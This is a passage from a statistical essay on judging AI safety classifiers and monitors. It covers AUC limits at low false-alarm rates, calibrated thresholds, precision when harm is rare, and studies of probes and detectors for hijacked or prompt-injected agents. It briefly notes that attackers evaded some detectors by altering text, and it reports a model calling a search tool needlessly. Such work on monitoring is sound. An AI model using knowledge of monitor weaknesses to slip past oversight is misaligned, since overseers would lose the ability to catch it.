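4. So $Ma\le 1-\mathrm{AUC}$, which gives

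$$\text{detection rate at } a\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{a}.$$

An AUC of 0.999 guarantees at least 90% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With an AUC of 0.99, the guaranteed minimum detection rate is 0% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 50% at 2%, and 90% at 10%. Guaranteeing 90% detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires an AUC of at least 0.9999.

The AUC alone cannot guarantee more than this bound, because some ROC curve attains it exactly. For an AUC of 0.999 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, one such curve rises along the left edge to a detection rate of 0.9, runs right to a false-alarm rate of 0.01, rises to a detection rate of 1, and then runs right to the corner. The area above the curve is a rectangle 0.01 wide and 0.1 high, which is 0.001, so the AUC is 0.999.

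With an AUC of 0.99, the area missing above the ROC curve can be a rectangle 0.01 wide that spans the full height of the plot. Every harmful item then scores below the top 1% of benign items and above the other 99%. This could happen if 1% of the benign traffic came from toxicologists and the classifier scored all their questions higher than real attacks. The filter would catch no harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and all of them at 1.1%.

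Such a cliff is an extreme case. If a higher score always means higher odds of harm, the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the worst concave curve with an AUC of 0.99 has a detection rate of 50%. This curve rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to 100% detection at a false-alarm rate of 2%. In general, a concave curve guarantees a detection rate at false-alarm rate $a$ of at least $1-\frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{2a}$ if that is at least one half, and $\frac{a}{2(1-\mathrm{AUC})}$ otherwise.

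A cluster of high-scoring hard negatives is enough to make the ROC curve non-concave. As Hand (2009) explains in *Measuring classifier performance*, an operator can restore concavity by choosing at random between two thresholds. However, this randomness gives attackers a reason to retry.

### What a bell-curve model predicts

People often have a more optimistic picture in mind, in which harmful and benign scores form two bell curves of the same width. If the benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, then

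$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{detection rate at } a=\Phi(\mu-z_a),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $z_a$ is the score that a share $a$ of benign items exceed. An AUC of 0.99 gives $\mu=3.29$. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, $z_a=2.33$, and $\Phi(0.96)$ is about 83%. At 0.1%, $z_a=3.09$, and the detection rate drops to 58%.

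| AUC | False-alarm rate | Guaranteed detection | Guaranteed if the curve is concave | Equal-variance normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The model assumes that some order-preserving rescaling would turn both sets of scores into bell curves of equal width, though the raw scores need not be bell-shaped. If the harmful scores were instead half as spread out as the benign ones after rescaling, with the AUC still at 0.99, detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would fall from 58% to 16%. If they were twice as spread out, it would rise to 85%. Benign traffic covers many more subjects than attacks do, so its scores may well be more spread out.

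Published classifiers have done both worse and better than the model predicts. The model predicts that the classifier Llorente-Saguer tested, with an AUC of 0.94, would detect 45% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it detected 30%. It predicts that MindGuard 8B, with an AUC of 0.982, would detect 90% of harmful turns at a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, but MindGuard did so at 3.1%. *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (2024) proposes concave models that assume less about the shape of the distributions, because most existing concave models are parametric and are inaccurate if their assumed shape is wrong.

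### A lower AUC with better detection

A classifier with a lower AUC can catch more harmful items at a low false-alarm rate, because the AUC only loosely constrains detection there. For example, suppose a judge gives only yes/no verdicts and catches 70% of harmful items with false alarms on 0.1% of benign ones. By the formula for verdicts, its AUC is $(0.70+0.999)/2$, or about 0.85. A second classifier that follows the equal-variance normal model and has an AUC of 0.95 catches 22% of harmful items at the same false-alarm rate.

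Out of 1,000 harmful items, the judge catches 700 and the other classifier catches about 220. The second classifier overtakes the judge only when the operator accepts false alarms on about 4% of benign items. Its higher AUC comes from false-alarm rates above that level, where it keeps improving and the judge does not.

ROC curves that cross like this are common. Hand points out that people usually compare classifiers of similar quality, often successive versions of the same one, so neither is likely to be ahead at every threshold. He cites a study in which one classifier dominated all the others on only one of ten datasets.

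Privacy research provides an example in membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) compares several such attacks. One based on quantile regression has the best detection at low false-alarm rates across the datasets, but another, RMIA, has a higher AUC on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The AUC results on CIFAR-100 are inconclusive.

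### Four tests with locked thresholds

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested how useful monitors with high AUCs are at a fixed threshold. In each of four settings, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible text, an activation probe, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate benign data and fixed them before the test, requiring each to keep the false-alarm rate within a limit of 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

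The table shows the joint monitor's results, with the false-alarm rate on the test data in brackets.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Benign units for setting the threshold | AUC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR | Whether a language model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
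| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor managed it.

Ranking is only part of the reason that detection in the first row is lower than the AUC seems to suggest. The calibration set had just 69 benign prompts, so the 95% confidence requirement pushed the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate up to the highest benign score in the set. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate on the test data was 0.7%, far below the budget. An equal-variance normal model with the same AUC would detect 48% at a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and 78% at 5%. The monitor therefore did better than the model would predict at 0.7%, and more benign prompts for calibration might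 have allowed a lower threshold.

The same setting shows how much a small difference in AUC can hide. Going from the text-only monitor to the joint one raised the AUC from 0.940 to 0.957. At the 5% budget, it raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 15 to 43 percentage points. (The false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.3% to 0.7%.)

In the LASR setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Gao repeated the analysis on the 762 unseen requests and got nearly the same results, with an AUC of 0.943 and detection rates of 70.7% and 77.4%.

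In a test on AgentDojo, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool's output containing an injected instruction, and Gao sampled ten attempts at each task. A secondary probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 for telling unsafe attempts from safe ones. At the 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% budget it detected four.

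These two numbers describe different units, and Gao warns against pairing them as if they were points on one curve. The AUC compares single attempts, while the budget applies to whole cases, and a case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts sets off the alarm. If each safe attempt had an independent 5% chance of doing so, a case with ten of them would have a $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, chance of a false alarm. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how strongly the attempts resemble each other. Keeping it at 5% requires a much higher threshold than one that suits single attempts. An operator whose agents retry tasks would face this problem, which an AUC over attempts doesn't measure.

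The test had only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance, so Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient". Detecting none of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

The 10% thresholds produced too many false alarms. Gao's main activation probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the joint monitor did so in 15. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would be under 0.2%, so the test cases evidently differed from those Gao used to set the threshold. The false alarms and detections were also uneven across tasks. At the 5% threshold, every correct detection came from the tasks that used Slack.

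The activation probe had a respectable AUC of 0.874 on ST-WebAgentBench, but the setting had too few benign units to give a detection rate. Gao's rule needs at least 59 independent benign units for a 5% false-alarm budget and 29 for a 10% budget, and this setting had 23. The monitors therefore raised no alarms, and reporting their false-alarm rate as 0% would have been misleading.

Gao also trained a LASR probe to rank well at false-alarm rates between 0 and 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. AUC and detection can therefore move in opposite directions, and choosing by AUC would have meant rejecting the probe that did better at this budget. The experiment doesn't show that this way of training is reliable. Gao calls it exploratory because the test results were already known, and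 a version aimed at the 5% budget cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Which thresholds the AUC averages over

Researchers have long argued about whether the AUC is a sensible way to compare classifiers. The argument began when Hand asked, in a 2009 paper, what the AUC implies about how serious errors are.

Let a false alarm have loss $c$ and a miss have loss $1-c$. If the score is a calibrated probability of harm, flagging every item that scores at least $c$ minimizes expected loss. For example, an operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm has $c=0.01$ and should flag anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful.

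When we don't know the costs in advance, we can average the loss over a range of possible values of $c$. The result depends on the weight each value gets. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, and let $h$ and $b$ be the densities of the harmful and benign scores. We can weight each $c$ by the overall density of the classifier's scores, $s(c)=\pi h(c)+(1-\pi)b(c)$.

1. At cost $c$, the expected loss per item is $c(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}(c)+(1-c)\,\pi\,\mathrm{miss}(c)$.
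2. Calibration means that $c=\pi h(c)/s(c)$ and $1-c=(1-\pi)b(c)/s(c)$. Multiplying the loss by the weight $s(c)$ cancels the denominators and leaves $\pi(1-\pi)\left[h(c)\,\mathrm{FPR}(c)+b(c)\,\mathrm{miss}(c)\right]$.
3. Integrating $h\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$ gives the chance that a random benign item outscores a random harmful one, which is $1-\mathrm{AUC}$. Integrating $b\cdot\mathrm{miss}$ gives the same chance.
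4. The average loss is therefore $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{AUC})$.

Ranking classifiers by AUC is the same as ranking them by average loss, with weights taken from each classifier's own scores. Suppose one classifier gives 30% of all traffic a probability near 1%, and another does so for only 5%. The AUC then puts about six times as much weight on the operator with $c=0.01$ for the first classifier as for the second. But the operator's costs haven't changed, and they shouldn't depend on which classifier is being tested. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

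Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that operators always choose the best threshold for their costs. They considered this too optimistic because many users don't know how to find the best threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best on new data.

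They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item and draw the costs separately from a uniform distribution. The expected loss is again a linear function of the AUC, but the weights are now the same for every classifier. When harmful and benign items count equally, the expected loss is $\frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{2}+\frac14$. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is usually poor.

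Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that this reading is coherent but call it inappropriate for most uses. In a screening programme, it would mean that the operator was as likely to send almost everyone for further tests as to send almost no one. Their *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in two million, where nobody would want to flag 90% of the population.

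A formula in *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) makes these equal weights easy to see. Rank $N$ items by score and flag the top $k$. Let $J_k$ be the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12+\frac1N\left(J_1+J_2+\dots+J_{N-1}\right).$$

The three harmful prompts scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four benign ones scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Flagging only the top prompt catches one of the three harmful prompts and no benign ones, so $J_1=1/3$. The next five values, $J_2$ to $J_6$, are 1/12, 5/12, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All six add up to 7/3, which gives the familiar AUC of $\frac12+\frac17\cdot\frac73\approx0.83$. The sum gives equal weight to $J_1$, for flagging one prompt, and $J_6$, for flagging six of the seven.

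Flach and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that the AUC judges each classifier by a different standard, but it doesn't help someone who runs a filter. Under their interpretation, for a filter on a million outputs, every policy from flagging one output to flagging all but one would get the same weight, so 99% of the weight would be on policies that flag more than 1% of the outputs.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended choosing the measure according to what the operator will know when setting the threshold. An operator who already has a fixed false-alarm budget therefore has little reason to average over every possible threshold.

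Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same cost distribution for every classifier. His original default peaks where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is a strange assumption when harm is rare. The later default peaks where $c$ equals the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a miss at that peak is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, but the distribution is so broad that only about 2% of its weight falls where a miss is at least 99 times as bad. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that people choose their own distribution if they can, and for a safety filter, doing so seems more useful than using either default.

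### Measures for low false-alarm rates

The simplest alternative is to report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued for this in privacy research in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. An attack that correctly identifies one person in a thousand and guesses about everyone else is a serious breach of privacy, yet its AUC is only about 0.5005. They recommend reporting detection at false-alarm rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. One established attack in their tests detected nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Some people working on AI alignment have since argued for the same practice, because detectors of deception or sabotage also look for rare but important events.

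*Partial AUC* is the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false-alarm rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average detection rate within that range. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate for a Fixed* (2019) explains that medicine limits the range because a screening test given to large numbers of healthy people needs very few false alarms. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) connects partial AUC to Hand's argument by averaging the loss over a limited range of thresholds. Averaging over every threshold gives Hand's formula for the full AUC.

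*Log-scale AUC* is the area under the ROC curve when the false-alarm axis is logarithmic. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, compute it from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas a partial AUC over 0 to 10% would give the range below 1% only a tenth of the weight. After dividing by the width of the range on the log axis, a classifier that guesses at random scores about 0.02, compared with 0.5 on ordinary AUC.

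All of these measures are averages over the harmful items, and they differ only in how much credit an item gets for its placement value.

| Placement value | AUC | Detection at 1% | Partial AUC, 0–1% | Log-scale AUC, 0.1–10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A harmful item that outscores 98% of benign items adds almost as much to the AUC as one that outscores all of them, but a filter set to a 1% false-alarm rate misses it.

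Applying the measures to the yes/no judge and the normal-model classifier shows that the choice of range matters. (The areas for the judge use the straight lines between its points.)

| Measure | Yes/no judge | Normal-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.850 | 0.950 |
| Partial AUC, 0–10%, divided by width | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Log-scale AUC, 0.1–10% | 0.706 | 0.514 |
| Partial AUC, 0–1%, divided by width | 0.666 | 0.375 |
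| Detection at 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 |

The two classifiers have nearly the same partial AUC up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, although one catches three times as many harmful items as the other at a rate of 0.1%. The partial AUCs are close because most of the range they cover lies above 4%, where the normal-model classifier catches more harmful items.

He and colleagues studied probes that detect requests about biological and chemical weapons. A few alarming words often trigger existing probes, so the team trained one that requires evidence from several parts of a conversation. The baseline AUC was already 0.974, and the new probe removed 31.2% of the remaining error, bringing it to about 0.982. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new probe improved the detection rate by 35.55%, a gain that a reader who saw only the AUCs might have missed.

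The log-scale AUC also depends on the choice of benign prompts. In the team's chemistry tests, the new probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.876 against harmless chats on other subjects and 0.680 against harmless chats about chemistry, with the same harmful prompts.

### Sampling noise

The AUC has the advantage of being more stable than detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. Each harmful item's contribution to the AUC changes smoothly with its placement value, while its contribution to detection changes all at once when it crosses the threshold. If a harmful item's placement value moves from 0.9% to 1.1%, its credit for detection at 1% drops from 1 to 0, but its credit in the log-scale AUC drops only from 0.52 to 0.48. He and colleagues prefer the log-scale AUC partly for this reason, and *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, calls partial AUC more stable than a single point.

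The threshold is a second source of noise. With 1,000 benign items, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows one false alarm, so one or two unusual prompts determine where the threshold goes. The table gives approximate standard errors for a hypothetical classifier that follows the equal-variance normal model with an AUC of 0.95 and is tested on 200 harmful items. The errors come from large-sample formulas, which are rough for the 0.1% rate with 1,000 benign items.

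| Measure | True value | Standard error, 1,000 benign items | Standard error, 100,000 benign items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Detection at 1% | 50% | 6 points | 4 points |
| Detection at 0.1% | 22% | 9 points | 3 points |

If we trusted the normal model, we could estimate the detection rate from the AUC instead of measuring it. Near an AUC of 0.95, an error of 0.008 in the AUC changes the estimated detection rate by about 3 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 benign items, that is a third of the error from measuring the detection rate directly.

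But the model can be wrong by much more than 9 points. With an AUC of 0.99, changing only the relative spread of the scores moved detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate from 16% to 85%. Gao likewise chose not to extrapolate from a fitted curve and used only the monitors' actual scores. It is better to collect more benign items, which are usually easy to get. With 100,000 of them, measuring detection directly is nearly as precise as estimating it from the AUC, and it doesn't require assuming a shape for the distributions.

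Averaging over a range of false-alarm rates can't make up for a shortage of benign items. One of the chemistry test sets that He and colleagues used, SmolInstruct, has only 50 benign prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2%. The range from 0.1% to 2% makes up 65% of the log-scale axis, and the highest-scoring benign prompt largely determines the result there. By contrast, their wild-chat set of biology tests has about 11,000 benign conversations, enough for 11 false alarms at a rate of 0.1%.

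Whichever measure testers use, they should choose the false-alarm rate or range before looking at the results. When the ROC curves of two classifiers cross, a tester who chooses afterwards can make either classifier look better.

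## How many alerts are right when harm is rare

Precision, the share of alerts that are genuine at the chosen threshold, depends partly on the prevalence of harmful outputs. The operator has to estimate prevalence separately because neither the AUC nor the ROC curve contains it.

### Calculating precision

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Correct alerts make up a share $\pi d$ of all traffic, and false alarms make up a share $(1-\pi)f$. So

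$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter detects 83% of harmful prompts with false alarms on 1% of benign ones. (The equal-variance normal model predicts these rates for an AUC of 0.99.) In a million prompts:

1. 100 prompts are harmful, and the filter flags 83 of them.
2. 999,900 prompts are benign, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.
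3. Of the 10,082 alerts, 83 are right, which is 0.8%.

A reviewer would have to read about 120 alerts to find one harmful prompt.

We can also write the formula in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{f}.$$

An alert from this filter multiplies the odds of harm by 83, but those odds start at only 1 to 9,999, so precision is just 0.8%. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more harm. By the formula, halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double precision, while raising the detection rate from 83% to 100% would raise precision only to 1.0%.

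The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more harmful prompts. The table shows the normal model's predictions for the same million prompts.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.001% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

The last row is the only one where most alerts are right, and there the filter misses 84 of the 100 harmful prompts. That row also depends on the extreme tail of the benign scores, which a test with a few thousand benign prompts can't measure.

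Precision cannot exceed the prevalence of harm divided by the share of traffic that the system flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that their classifiers refuse 0.05% of production traffic. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in five could be correct, however good the classifiers were.

### The AUC as a queue

An AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of benign prompts score above a randomly chosen harmful one. If reviewers read prompts from the highest score down and a million of them are benign, they will read an average of 10,000 benign prompts before reaching a randomly chosen harmful one. With an AUC of 0.999 the average is 1,000, and with 0.9999 it is 100.

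The average can be much higher than the median, because a few badly ranked harmful prompts raise it a lot. In the normal model with an AUC of 0.99, half of the harmful prompts have fewer than about 500 benign prompts ahead of them. With 100 harmful prompts in the queue, reviewers would find 50 of them after reading about 550 prompts, so about 9% of what they read would be harmful. But another classifier with the same AUC could rank every harmful prompt behind exactly 10,000 benign ones, and its first 10,000 alerts would all be false.

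### How rare harm is in practice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives official estimates. The last column of the table shows the precision a filter with our 83% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would have if it checked each message.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Precision per message |
|---|---|---|---|
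| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 4.0% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.4% |

For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. The figures measure signs of distress in users, so they don't measure how often people attack the system or how often it produces harmful output. OpenAI calls them initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

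Measurement is hard partly because people often use a classifier to estimate the prevalence. If we simply counted the alerts from our filter, we would put the prevalence at about 1% when it is really 0.01%. We can correct for the false alarms by calculating

$$\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{d-f},$$

but this requires a very precise value for $f$. If we believe the false-alarm rate is 1.00% and it is actually 1.01%, our estimate comes out at 0.022%, more than twice the true prevalence.

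Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used language models to grade responses from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model calls a search tool just to do arithmetic. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. Before looking at that figure, the team had predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 by using GPT-5.4 to generate new responses in conversations with an earlier model.

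This was their largest error for GPT-5.4, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. But an operator who relied on this forecast would have expected far too few of the alerts to be correct. A monitor with an 83% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 1.4% at the predicted rate of harm and 23% at the actual rate.

Rates also vary greatly between kinds of harm. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the rates of different failures in OpenAI's models spanned four orders of magnitude. *Who’s in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations, depending on the subject, had the potential to fundamentally compromise the user's own judgment. The rates were much higher in personal domains such as relationships.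 Calculating precision therefore requires the prevalence of the particular harm in the particular traffic.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect in real detectors that check the record of an AI agent's finished session for signs that a prompt injection hijacked the agent. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

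Their main test used AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions in banking, email, web, coding and medical settings. The test pool had 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary benign ones and 225 hard negatives. The team set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. It flags a session if any action fails.

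| Detector | AUC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour, such as the number of different tools used | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Regression on behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Recurrent network reading the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
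| Regression on the words in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

The regression on behaviour and tool names has an AUC of 0.879. In the test pool, where half the sessions were hijacked, about 80% of its alerts were right. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector with the same threshold produces 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.004.

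Precision also depends on the mix of benign sessions. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 if all benign sessions are ordinary, 0.076 if 27% are hard negatives, as in the test pool, and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. Like the AUC, the overall false-alarm rate is a weighted average over types of benign item, so a precision figure should be reported with a description of the benign traffic as well as the attack rate.

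The regression on words scored well mostly because it had learned how AgentDrift was made. Each category of session came from its own template, and the word "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of ordinary benign training sessions and only 5% of hijacked ones. The team then tested the detectors, without retraining them, on recorded agent runs from a second benchmark, AgentDojo. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The regression on behaviour and tool names flagged 22.4% of the benign runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so a flagged run would be about as likely to be hijacked as one picked at random.

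Detecting hijacked runs was possible. When the team trained the same kinds of detector on other AgentDojo tasks, the detectors' AUCs were between 0.741 and 0.996. The regression on words was again the best, this time because five fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly all hijacked runs and no benign ones.

AlignmentCheck, which the team had not trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo than the transferred detectors, with an AUC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. But the Llama version raised false alarms on 17.3% of benign runs and the Claude version on 3.8%, so at a 2% attack rate their precision was 0.096 and 0.320, respectively. The precision for Claude is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.203 to 0.591, and the same version had a precision of only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so both versions' results on that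 benchmark may be too optimistic.

Precision can also fall when the agents start using new tools. As the team hid more tool names from the regression on behaviour and tool names, its false-alarm rate on AgentDrift rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would then be about 3% even if it caught every hijacked session. Its AUC fell much less, from 0.879 to 0.787.

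None of these figures accounts for attackers who adapt to the detector. The team found that changing a superficial property of the text attackers control could greatly reduce some detectors' scores on hijacked sessions. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still work.

### Tests with no false alarms

When a test produces no false alarms, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence, but the reliability of that figure depends on how many benign items were tested. The regression on words raised no false alarms on 825 sessions, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision could be as low as 77.1%.

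The bound is much weaker for smaller tests. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by the software company ImproveIT Solutions, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score had an AUC of 1.000, and its recommended actions caught 85.6% of the harmful cases with no false alarms.

But there were fewer than 120 harmless cases, so the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 3.2%. Tuzhykov combined that upper limit with the lower limit for detection to get a cautious estimate of precision, which was 73% at a prevalence of 10% and 20% at a prevalence of 1%. The same calculation at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 gives about 0.2%. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, but we can't estimate how many fewer from this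 test.

### The dispute over precision–recall curves

Precision changes with prevalence and the ROC curve does not, so many researchers recommend the precision–recall curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers of varying quality on balanced and imbalanced data, including some that ranked well at the top of the list and some that ranked poorly there. They also surveyed the measures used in life-science papers and re-analysed a study of a tool for finding microRNA genes.

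Others argue that this has become too general a rule. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations and a case study to argue that the ROC curve is robust to class imbalance and that its critics misinterpret the difference between ROC and precision–recall curves. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the precision–recall area is better for imbalanced data. They found that papers often made the claim without a citation or credited it to sources that had not argued it.

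McDermott and colleagues also worked out how the two areas differ. If we set the threshold at the score of each harmful item in turn, the AUC is one minus the average false-alarm rate at those thresholds. The precision–recall area is the average precision at the same thresholds. Since

$$1-\text{precision}=(1-\pi)\cdot\frac{\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{share of all items flagged}},$$

a given false-alarm rate costs more when the classifier has flagged only a few items. Average precision therefore puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking.

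For example, suppose six prompts, from highest to lowest score, are benign, harmful, benign, benign, harmful and benign. A benign prompt is directly above a harmful one in two places, and we can swap the two prompts in either pair.

| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| Swap the first and second prompts | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Swap the fourth and fifth prompts | 0.625 | 0.50 |

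Both swaps raise the AUC by the same amount, but the swap at the top raises average precision five times as much. McDermott and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general, at any prevalence.

The choice between the two areas therefore depends on which mistakes matter. If a small team can review only the highest-scoring prompts, the top of the ranking matters most. If missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm, a harmful prompt near the bottom may be the most serious mistake, and average precision gives it the least weight. McDermott and colleagues make this point about serious misses, regardless of class imbalance.

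Their other objection is that choosing by average precision can sacrifice performance on groups in which harm is rarer. They simulated one group with a prevalence of 5% and another with 1%, then repeatedly made whichever small random changes to the ranking most improved average precision. The AUC within the 1% group fell, whereas choosing the changes by overall AUC raised the AUCs of both groups together. Results on real datasets mostly followed this pattern when the groups' prevalences were further apart, but were mixed when they were similar. A developer who selects safety classifiers by average precision could likewise neglect a topic or language in which harmful prompts are rare.

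Precision–recall curves are also harder to estimate. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that they are imprecise in small samples with few positives. It also cites Davis and Goadrich (2006), who showed that the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves can rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross.

The critics are right that imbalance doesn't distort the AUC, but an operator who wants to know what fraction of alerts will be right still needs precision. If the prevalence and threshold are known, precision at that threshold gives this fraction directly, without averaging over a whole curve.

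### Reweighting to a stated prevalence

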